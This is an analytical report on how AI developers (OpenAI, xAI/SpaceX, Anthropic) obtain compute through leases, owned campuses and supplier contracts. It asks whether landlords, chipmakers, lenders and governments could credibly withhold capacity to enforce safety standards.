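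In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a data center campus that SB Energy plans to build in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will own and operate the campus. OpenAI (2026) gave its computing capacity as about 8 GW, more than the whole Stargate program had planned a year earlier. The often-quoted figure of 10 GW is the amount of new energy infrastructure planned for the campus. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032.

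OpenAI will start paying for each part of the campus only when SB Energy finishes it. SB Energy must first finance the data center, a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Even the lease needed outside credit support, so Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, is guaranteeing part of the project and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI backs out.

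At the SB Energy site, there are fewer companies between OpenAI and the building than at Abilene, where OpenAI rents from a cloud company that rents from the developer, Crusoe. SB Energy therefore has more direct leverage over OpenAI than Crusoe does. Others also have a say, since the Department of Energy controls some of the land and the project still needs permits, environmental reviews and financing.

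But SB Energy's finances are unusual for a powerful landlord. In the first half of 2026 it lost $3.2 billion on revenue of $139 million, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*, a Korean report on its stock-market filing. BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported that revenue had risen 66.4%, but this was from a very low base for a company planning a campus on this scale. SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion by listing its shares, possibly as early as September. It later considered waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

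SB Energy's future depends heavily on OpenAI paying rent in Ohio and Milam County. OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy and has the right to acquire 3.99 million new shares. SB Energy would therefore find it very hard to turn OpenAI away over a safety dispute, particularly while relying on OpenAI's lease to sell shares to investors.

### What OpenAI owns

OpenAI is still pursuing ownership. In July 2026 it announced Project Camellia, a 3.2 GW campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that it is designing and developing itself. Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026) found that an OpenAI affiliate had paid $773.6 million that month for about 1,440 acres. OpenAI has not yet built a data center on the land.

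County leaders put the project's cost at $20 billion. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute strategy, estimated more than $30 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). As of July, OpenAI had not decided how to finance or operate the campus, or chosen a finance and development partner. It could still design the building and have someone else own it, as in Milam County.

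Even if OpenAI owns the campus, it will depend on Georgia Power for electricity. The utility has agreed to supply the 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, under a 25-year contract. It may cut deliveries by up to 1 GW, nearly a third of the total, when demand is high. The contract ties these cuts to the state of the grid, not to anything OpenAI does with its models.

The project also depends on local government. The county's development authority approved a 50% property tax cut for 15 years (Van Brimmer, *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center*, 2026). County commissioners approved the site plan in November but put off until January a decision on a moratorium on data centers, and OpenAI needs more approvals before it can build (Effingham Herald, *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium*, 2026). Because OpenAI has already paid for the land, it would find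 a county's refusal of a permit much harder to work around than a cloud company's refusal of a contract. Residents who object to noise or higher electricity bills can also delay the new capacity, even though they aren't trying to enforce AI safety standards.

OpenAI seems to know this. On November 5 it published commitments for future US campuses that it "owns and operates" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). It promised to pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades, to protect other customers if it cancelled or delayed a project, to publish construction plans before building, and not to make local officials sign broad non-disclosure agreements. Deutscher (*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, 2026) noted that this came two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs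 on data center construction. Voters had also approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. OpenAI was offering concessions to people who could withhold something it needed, much as it had offered Microsoft larger cloud purchases.

### Could Oracle afford to refuse?

OpenAI rents its Stargate data centers for now, so their owners can still refuse to supply it. Those owners would also be hard to replace, because SB Energy will need about two years to deliver its first 800 megawatts in Ohio and OpenAI would be unlikely to find several gigawatts of empty data centers elsewhere. This suggests that OpenAI's failure to own Stargate helps anyone who wants suppliers to enforce safety standards.

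But OpenAI's landlords have spent enormous sums to serve it. Oracle is the best test of how much they depend on OpenAI because it publishes its accounts. In September 2026, Oracle's contracted revenue (sales signed but not yet delivered) was $664 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). If nearly all of the $300 billion OpenAI contract was still undelivered, OpenAI accounted for up to 45% of that total. The same contract is about 21% of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to infrastructure by October 2025, so by this measure Oracle depends on OpenAI about twice as much as OpenAI depends on Oracle.

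The contract averages $60 billion a year over five years. Oracle expects total revenue of at least $90 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027.

Oracle has also had to raise money to deliver. In November it sold about $9.9 billion of new shares and issued about $10 billion of notes at interest rates between 7% and 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Interest on the notes is between $700 million and $865 million a year. The rest of the plan relies on credit from equipment sellers, prepayments from customers and hardware that customers supply.

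On November 20 Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary. It does not expect to bring in more cash than it spends before December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 fiscal year begins. A long interruption in OpenAI's payments before then would leave Oracle short of cash, after it had told investors that it would not need more money from them.

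A short refusal would cost Oracle much less. All of its cloud infrastructure customers combined brought in $7.4 billion in the quarter to August, or about $2.5 billion a month. Switching off OpenAI for a month would therefore have cost Oracle at most $2.5 billion in revenue, plus any damages a court awarded. Oracle was already spending about $1.8 billion a month more than its cash income, so the loss could have more than doubled the shortfall. That would be painful, but Oracle could survive it. The company raised $20 billion in a few days in November, and Oracle (2026) reported that quarterly earnings per share were up 55%. Carrying out the threat will cost more each quarter as OpenAI takes over more buildings.

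The argument from debt also leaves out the other tenants Oracle could find. Oracle needs someone to rent its machines, but its lenders don't mind who it is, as long as the tenant can pay. Magouyrk told investors that every chip whose contract expired in the quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20% higher price, although most of them were at least four years old. Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's chips. Before OpenAI took Abilene, Elon Musk's xAI was going to use it, but xAI withdrew because it thought construction was too slow.

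So while chips are scarce, Oracle could probably find new customers for a building or two quite quickly. Replacing OpenAI across more than 5 GW would be much harder, because very few companies could take on a contract that large. Oracle's most believable threat is a limited one, such as refusing to sell OpenAI more capacity or to renew what it has. Withholding a building Oracle has already promised would breach the contract, and nobody has published a safety clause that would excuse it.

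In a glut, even that limited threat would be much weaker, because Oracle would be paying 7% or more on its newest debt and would have no other customer waiting to replace OpenAI.

Before they lend the money, the funders of the Georgia campus will be in a stronger position than Oracle, because if they refused, they would lose only the profit they could have made on the deal.

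## xAI's self-built data centers and their rental to Anthropic

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, pulled out of Abilene because it thought construction was too slow. It built its own data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and generates most of their electricity itself. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI. Three months later SpaceX began renting the data centers' machines to Anthropic, one of xAI's direct competitors.

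### Building without waiting for the grid

xAI's lease on an empty Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis began on March 22, 2024. xAI named the site Colossus. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter Measured AI, reports that by July xAI was running 100,000 Nvidia chips there, drawing about 130 megawatts (MW). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of its stock-market prospectus, says construction took 122 days, compared with about two years for an ordinary 100 MW data center on a new site. The 122-day figure looks right, since July 22 was 122 days after the lease began. xAI then doubled the number of chips in about 92 days.

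xAI saved time by reusing a factory and leasing much of the equipment, but it probably saved the most time by using temporary gas turbines to help power Colossus before a 150 MW electricity supply was ready. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that generates the region's power, approved that supply in November 2024, and it started the following May. By then xAI had been running Colossus for more than nine months.

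In February 2025, xAI bought a warehouse about eight miles away for a larger site, Colossus 2. According to SpaceX, setting up the first group of chips there took 91 days. But the building came online in January 2026, more than ten months after the purchase, so the 91 days presumably exclude much of the warehouse conversion. In December 2025, xAI bought another warehouse just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and had it running by the end of March 2026. SpaceX counts this building as part of Colossus 2, while Measured AI calls it Colossus 3.

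The table gives Measured AI's figures for the first half of 2026.

| Building | Online | Nvidia chips | Computing power | Source of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | July 2024 | Over 220,000 | Over 300 MW | Grid and 15 gas turbines |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | January 2026 | About 350,000 | About 450 MW | Southaven gas plant |
| Colossus 2, Southaven | Early 2026 | About 200,000 | About 250 MW | Southaven gas plant |

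These add up to about 1 GW. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX kept building and had 1.4 GW of capacity by the middle of the year, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier.

Colossus 2 is almost entirely off the grid. The Memphis utility supplies the Tennessee building with only about 0.5 MW. The rest comes from a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, which xAI acquired in July 2025 and is turning into a 1.2 GW gas plant with 41 turbines. xAI is using portable turbines until the plant is ready. It also has large Tesla batteries to smooth out power demand, because thousands of chips training a model together start and stop at the same moment. Musk has described swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which would strain a small private power system.

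### What xAI still needed

xAI didn't need a cloud provider or a data-center developer, and at Colossus 2 it hardly needed an electric utility. None of these companies could enforce a safety standard by shutting it out. But xAI still bought all of its accelerators from Nvidia. SpaceX hopes to make its own chips through a project called Terafab, although the partners had not agreed on any specific plans when it filed its prospectus.

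xAI also needed other people's money. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which consists of xAI and the social network X, had $3.2 billion of revenue and spent $12.7 billion on capital investment. The investment firm Valor Equity Partners raised $5.4 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. The private-credit firm Apollo provided $3.5 billion of this, and Nvidia also contributed. The turbines for the permanent gas plant belong to a joint venture that Solaris Energy Infrastructure operates and half owns. A lender, Stonebriar, finances them at 9.85% interest. xAI had replaced its utility with a turbine company and that company's lender.

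OpenAI couldn't borrow enough on its own to build data centers. xAI was losing money too, but some of its funders were close to Musk. Antonio Gracias, the founder of Valor, one of those funders, has sat on SpaceX's board for more than 15 years. After xAI and SpaceX merged, SpaceX could also show lenders its satellite internet business, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. A lender that wanted to attach a safety condition to a loan would have had to compete with investors who already trusted Musk.

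TVA and the Memphis utility agreed to provide the 150 MW only if xAI would cut its demand by 50% to 80% when the grid was under strain. They expected to ask for this four or five times a year, for two to four hours each time, and could ultimately stop supplying xAI if it refused. xAI accepted, and was connected less than a year after asking. The cuts were a small burden because xAI could switch to its batteries and turbines. This is roughly how supporters of supplier leverage would like a safety condition to work, though losing some grid power for a few hours is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

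### Air permits and the courts

A company that buys electricity from a utility can mostly leave air-pollution permits to the utility. xAI generated its own electricity, so it had to answer to environmental regulators and to anyone with the right to sue.

In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted about 35 temporary turbines at Colossus 1 from the air, most of them without permits. It demanded that the authorities order xAI to stop running them and fine it $25,000 a day. xAI began removing them around May, as grid power and 15 permitted turbines became available to replace them.

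Mississippi was more welcoming. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator decided that portable turbines were "mobile sources" and did not need permits if each stayed on its trailer and was on site for less than twelve months. xAI started bringing in turbines in August. The governor called xAI's investment the largest economic development project in the state's history, and local governments cut the property tax on the gas plant by two-thirds.

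The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sued on April 14, 2026, under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens take polluters to court. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the complaint covered 27 turbines. Measured AI puts the number on the site at 33 on the day of the suit, 57 a month later and 59 in June. An expert for the NAACP estimated that the 57 turbines could emit about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twelve times the figure in xAI's application for the permanent plant. The court has not ruled on that estimate.

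In June the federal government asked to join the case to have it dismissed. It argued that the suit threatened national security, relying partly on a military official's account of how US forces use Grok. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join but could not end the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether xAI had broken the law.

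Public authorities have so far done little to slow xAI. The state regulator exempted the turbines, the federal government took xAI's side, and xAI kept adding turbines after the suit began. The NAACP needed more than six months just to overcome attempts to dismiss its case. Even if the NAACP wins, xAI may by then have finished the permanent plant, which has a permit, and no longer need the portable turbines.

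But the October 30 ruling undercuts the exemption xAI had relied on. If the judge ordered the portable turbines off before the permanent plant was ready, Colossus 2 would have almost no grid power to fall back on, and batteries can't run a data center for long. The order would stop about 550,000 chips, including ones that Anthropic and Google rent. Because xAI bypassed the utility, most of its computing power depends on a single power plant and on how one court views that plant.

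### Renting to Anthropic

By spring 2026 xAI had more computing power than Grok could use. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that Grok was bringing in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion and didn't have enough computing power (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*). xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, and on May 6 the companies announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1.

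The deal soon grew to cover about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and 2, according to SpaceX's June prospectus. Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June while the machines came online, then $1.25 billion a month, or about $3,850 per chip, until May 2029. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic's own filing in October gave much larger figures. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The agreements kept the 90-day clause, but neither company could use it until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest possible exits are in April and May 2027.

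SpaceX also signed contracts with other developers. In June, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, starting in October. Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models, agreed to rent fewer chips for $150 million a month. Both contracts have 90-day exit clauses too.

Musk said the short commitment was SpaceX's idea, writing on X that he had thought "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

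### Musk's safety condition

After the announcement in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He said the company reserved the right to take the machines back if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). A compute provider was publicly threatening to withdraw from a frontier developer on safety grounds, as the proposals for supplier leverage recommend.

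It isn't clear that the contracts give SpaceX such a right. Neither company has published them. Roytburg found nothing about it in the press release, and SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its prospectus covers the price, the term, the notice period and the ownership of Anthropic's models and data, but doesn't mention harm. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX in May whether it should file the contracts. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, because they were ordinary business agreements and it did not substantially depend on them.

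In the long run SpaceX doesn't need a harm clause, because it can end the deal for any reason with 90 days' notice. A harm clause would matter if SpaceX wanted the machines back immediately or before it was allowed to give notice. Under the October terms, it cannot give notice until January. Unless the contracts contain an unpublished harm clause, SpaceX has no right to reclaim the compute before April 2027, whatever Anthropic's models do. Under the June terms, it could have had the compute back by early November 2026. SpaceX gave up that earlier exit in a deal that more than doubled the monthly rent. Microsoft made a similar trade when it gave up its exclusive position in return for cloud purchases.

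Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX has published no criteria for harm and named no outside judge. After the stock listing, Musk would hold about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, so nobody else there could easily overrule him. He has also changed his opinion of Anthropic quickly, calling the company "evil" in February and saying in May that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff and was impressed. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of surviving for two years, and attributed the remaining risk to Musk, who "can change his mind".

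A larger problem is that SpaceX competes with Anthropic and would gain customers for Grok if Anthropic had to limit the use of its Claude models. If SpaceX accused Claude of harming humanity, Anthropic and others would have good reason to suspect a commercial motive. Musk has also said that SpaceX might take the compute back for a reason unrelated to Claude's safety: if its own capacity became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*.

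SpaceX's threat to take back the machines has less influence on Anthropic's behavior if SpaceX might also take them back for other reasons, because obeying a demand helps Anthropic only if it makes a cutoff less likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose that losing the machines would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and that Anthropic sees a 20% chance of SpaceX taking them back for its own reasons, rising to 25% if Anthropic rejects a safety demand. Agreeing to the demand lowers the risk by only five percentage points, which is worth $500 million. If SpaceX would take the machines back only over safety, agreeing would remove the full 25% risk, which is worth $2.5 billion. Any supplier that has other reasons to cut off a customer will have the same problem.

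SpaceX could make its condition more believable by letting an independent evaluator decide whether Anthropic had violated it. But SpaceX would then give up some of its discretion, which Musk's comments about needing the compute back suggest he values.

### How fast Anthropic could replace the machines

Anthropic depends heavily on SpaceX for now. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX received about $5.0 billion from its largest customer that quarter. If this was the same money, SpaceX received about half of the $9.9 billion. Its share of the machines Anthropic used would have been smaller, since Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than the same machines under a long contract.

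Ninety days is a short time to replace that much computing capacity. SpaceX says xAI needed 91 days to get about 110,000 chips running at Colossus 2, and few companies build faster. Anthropic was already renting about three times that many chips under the June agreements, and the rent has since more than doubled.

Anthropic has ordered plenty of other capacity, but much of it will arrive too late to cover an early end to the SpaceX rental. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cancellable or depend on a provider obtaining financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic could be short of capacity from April until at least the autumn. It would probably cut research before it turned away paying customers.

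Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Anthropic intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier it drops. SpaceX's threat would therefore do the most damage in the first half of 2027.

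### SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic

SpaceX would also lose a lot by carrying out the threat. One unnamed buyer, "Customer B", provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, up from 19.5% in the second. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg relied on a single anonymous source, but the payments fit the contract, averaging about $1.7 billion a month, between the $1.25 billion that Anthropic agreed to in June and the $3.1 billion due from December. SpaceX's AI business also made its first profit in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨).

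SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, the machines "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. It had a motive to say so, because admitting that it substantially depended on Anthropic would have obliged it to file the contracts. It was also describing the June deal, under which the rent was less than half the current amount. Like Oracle, SpaceX could probably find new tenants for only part of the capacity.

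SpaceX has two advantages over Oracle, though. It could use the machines for Grok instead of leaving them idle while it looked for tenants, and it has income from rockets and satellite internet. Losing $3.1 billion a month in rent would be painful and would embarrass SpaceX in front of its new shareholders, but it would get back several hundred thousand chips and weaken a competitor.

That makes SpaceX's threat more credible than Oracle's. But much of that credibility comes from what SpaceX would gain as a competitor, which is also the reason to doubt that it would use the threat only for safety. No one could use the same threat against SpaceX's own models, because Grok runs on machines that SpaceX controls.

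Anthropic can threaten to leave, however, because the notice clause applies to both sides. It could in principle demand that SpaceX get permits for its turbines, or let outsiders test Grok, as a condition of staying. xAI built Colossus to avoid waiting for suppliers, but SpaceX now relies on one customer for about a third of its revenue. Anthropic can't easily make such demands while it is short of machines. Doing so will be easier in late 2027 if its own data centers open on time and SpaceX has not found other tenants.

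## Anthropic: many suppliers and dedicated data centers

Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX mainly to get through a shortage. It has signed longer contracts for most of its future computing power with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and it has begun leasing chips and data centers more directly. Anthropic disclosed many of the terms in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, and in the amendments it filed in November.

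### Four kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Moving work between these chips is difficult because software tuned for one type may run badly on another, or not at all. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs to run on which chips at which cloud provider. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company credits this software with lowering its costs and making it less dependent on any one supplier.

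A developer that loses a supplier has to find other machines and then get its models running on them. If Google withdrew its TPUs, a developer whose code ran only on TPUs might spend months adapting it for Nvidia chips. Anthropic could probably skip most of that work. But it would still have to find replacement machines, and it says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it is available.

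For now, the software's main benefit in a dispute is that Anthropic could move customers' work onto whatever chips it still had and cut research instead.

Anthropic's mix of chips may become less varied. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share will peak in 2027 and that custom chips from Broadcom will make up more than 70% by the end of the decade. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, and InterCapital puts Broadcom's planned deliveries to Anthropic at about 3.5 GW between 2027 and 2031. 22V's forecast is not Anthropic's stated plan, but if it is right, Anthropic will depend heavily on one family of chips even though it uses many data center providers.

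### What Anthropic has promised each supplier

The table combines terms from the filings, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The yearly figure for each of the three cloud companies is the contract minimum divided evenly over the contract's length, but actual payments will start lower and rise.

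| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | As above, or for any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
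| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic also has smaller suppliers. It has committed up to $86 billion to the specialist compute providers Nscale and Lambda, according to a draft prospectus that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. It has also committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company.

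Google's minimum is about 14% of everything Anthropic had committed to by early November, Amazon's about 12% and Microsoft's 5%. These shares, which cover computing power that Anthropic will receive over many years, are close to that of the small supplier in the invented example, which could threaten a loss of only $0.45 billion. But Anthropic's current use is split much less evenly among suppliers, since SpaceX alone probably received about half of its compute spending in the third quarter.

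Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft these minimums even if it uses less. However, unless the contracts contain an undisclosed safety clause, a supplier that stopped providing machines to Anthropic would presumably commit the kind of breach that allows Anthropic to cancel. Amazon would then risk losing the rest of its $110 billion, about 19% of all the future cloud sales it had under contract at the end of September.

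### From $542 billion to $901 billion

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. In October Anthropic left the total blank in its prospectus, and reporters added up different parts of the document. Forlini got $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of compute deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031. Kahn's figure of up to $750 billion also included chip leases.

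Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic filled in the blank on November 2 with $895.4 billion. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The new total is larger mainly because it covers all kinds of purchases and leases, including those Anthropic signed after September. Anthropic also added some new spending between the filings, such as another $6.8 billion for Google.

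The November total also appears to leave out the TPU estimate that Forlini had included, since Anthropic excludes it from its table of obligations. Adding it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but that can't be right. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to at most $105 billion at that time.

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion by the end of September 2027, and expects $451.6 billion of it to come due before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

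Nearly a quarter of the November 2 total, $213.8 billion, was cancellable or conditional. Some of the conditions are outside both companies' control. Cape Fear Advisors report that Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing, and that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers could no longer get financing, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

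Lenders therefore have some leverage over Anthropic even when they don't lend to it. If a bank refused to finance Lambda, Anthropic could lose access to machines it expects to use. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centers. Musk rents out competing capacity and has reason to disparage smaller rivals, but Anthropic's own warning suggests the risk is real. As with OpenAI's data centers, though, these lenders are worried about repayment, not safety.

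### Anthropic Direct

Through a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and keeps them in data centers dedicated to its use. Partners obtain the land, power and buildings, and they run the data centers. Anthropic will not own the data centers in the way that xAI owns Colossus 2, although the headline on Forlini's article said that Anthropic planned to set up its own. The first opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services.

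When Anthropic rents from Amazon, it uses computers that Amazon owns, houses and controls. Under Anthropic Direct, it makes separate deals for the building and the chips, committing to the building first and choosing the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Chip sellers then have to compete for space that Anthropic already has, so Anthropic is in a better bargaining position than a developer that has ordered chips but has nowhere to put them.

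Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. On June 30 it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, more than six times the figure at the end of 2025, according to Global Data Center Hub. The lease figure covers years of rent, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but a company building its own data centers on this scale would spend far more than $482 million in six months. Anthropic expects to spend a growing share of its infrastructure money on equipment and property, so it may own more in future.

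Leasing in this way still reduces suppliers' leverage. Amazon can stop Anthropic from using Amazon's computers by closing an account. If Fluidstack stopped operating a data center that was already running, Anthropic would still hold the leases and could probably hire another operator for the same building and chips. A company that has leased out chips can't usually take them back while the customer pays the rent. The partners have much more leverage before a site opens, because until then Anthropic has only a contract for capacity it needs. At the end of June, the full $321.4 billion was for sites that had not yet opened.

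Anthropic describes the program partly as a way to depend less on its competitors. But it still relies on some of its cloud providers and chip partners, which have provided capital or guaranteed credit for part of the build-out. Broadcom, for instance, leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers to finance the rent.

Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years, with prices that rise annually. Some planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases.

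### Suppliers that are also competitors, investors and customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns that the three companies need computing power for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. They could also learn about Anthropic's business from its orders and use the information to compete with it.

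This creates the same difficulty as Musk's safety condition. If Google supplied fewer TPUs than Anthropic wanted and gave safety as the reason, Anthropic would suspect that Google needed the chips for its own Gemini models.

Google and Amazon already attach conditions to their investments in Anthropic. Zinner explains that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and can provide up to $20 billion more until December 2030. The additional money depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets and on conditions in some of its compute contracts with other companies. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement and offers up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

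These investors could have made the same money depend on an outside safety review. Instead, the conditions Zinner describes reward Anthropic for growing, which slightly discourages it from slowing down over safety concerns. If Anthropic delayed new capacity because it was worried about a model, it could also delay its next $5 billion from Amazon. Anthropic could probably manage that delay, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

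Anyone trying to organize Anthropic's suppliers would first have to identify them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, counting Google's shares and its cloud contract separately. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

### What a refusal by Google would cost

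Google is a good test of the leverage formula on real figures because it has the largest minimum contract. Neither company publishes Google's share of Anthropic's compute, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $4.9 billion on items other than short-term compute. Dividing that $4.9 billion between Google and Amazon in proportion to their yearly minimums gives Google $2.9 billion, or about 30% of the total. This overstates Google's share by ignoring smaller suppliers, but also understates it by ignoring the higher price of short-term machines.

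Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, or $5.65 billion a month. If losing 30% of its compute cost it 30% of its revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion a month. Over 12 months, the short end of Anthropic's 12-to-18-month purchasing time, it would lose about $20 billion. The table starts with the 25% chance of refusal from the invented example, then changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

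| Assumption | Expected cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 25% chance of refusal, no replacements for 12 months | $5.1 billion |
| Replacement machines arrive evenly over the year | $2.5 billion |
| Anthropic avoids half the lost revenue by cutting research | $1.3 billion |
| The chance of refusal is 5% | $0.25 billion |

On the first line, Anthropic would accept a safety demand that cost it $5 billion, while on the last it would reject one that cost $300 million. The 5% is a guess, but 25% seems too high for a company that owns about 14% of Anthropic and would be risking a contract worth at least $121.3 billion. The formula also leaves out the harm that cutting research would do to Anthropic's next model, which could matter more to Anthropic than a year's lost sales.

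The result also depends on spare capacity. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfiguration and slower service. That is far below the $20 billion loss in the example, even though SpaceX was a very large supplier. The difference is presumably because PitchBook assumed that Anthropic could find capacity elsewhere, which might not be possible in a severe shortage.

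### The Pentagon's designation

In early 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic's suppliers to drop it. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors. If they had followed his statement literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute.

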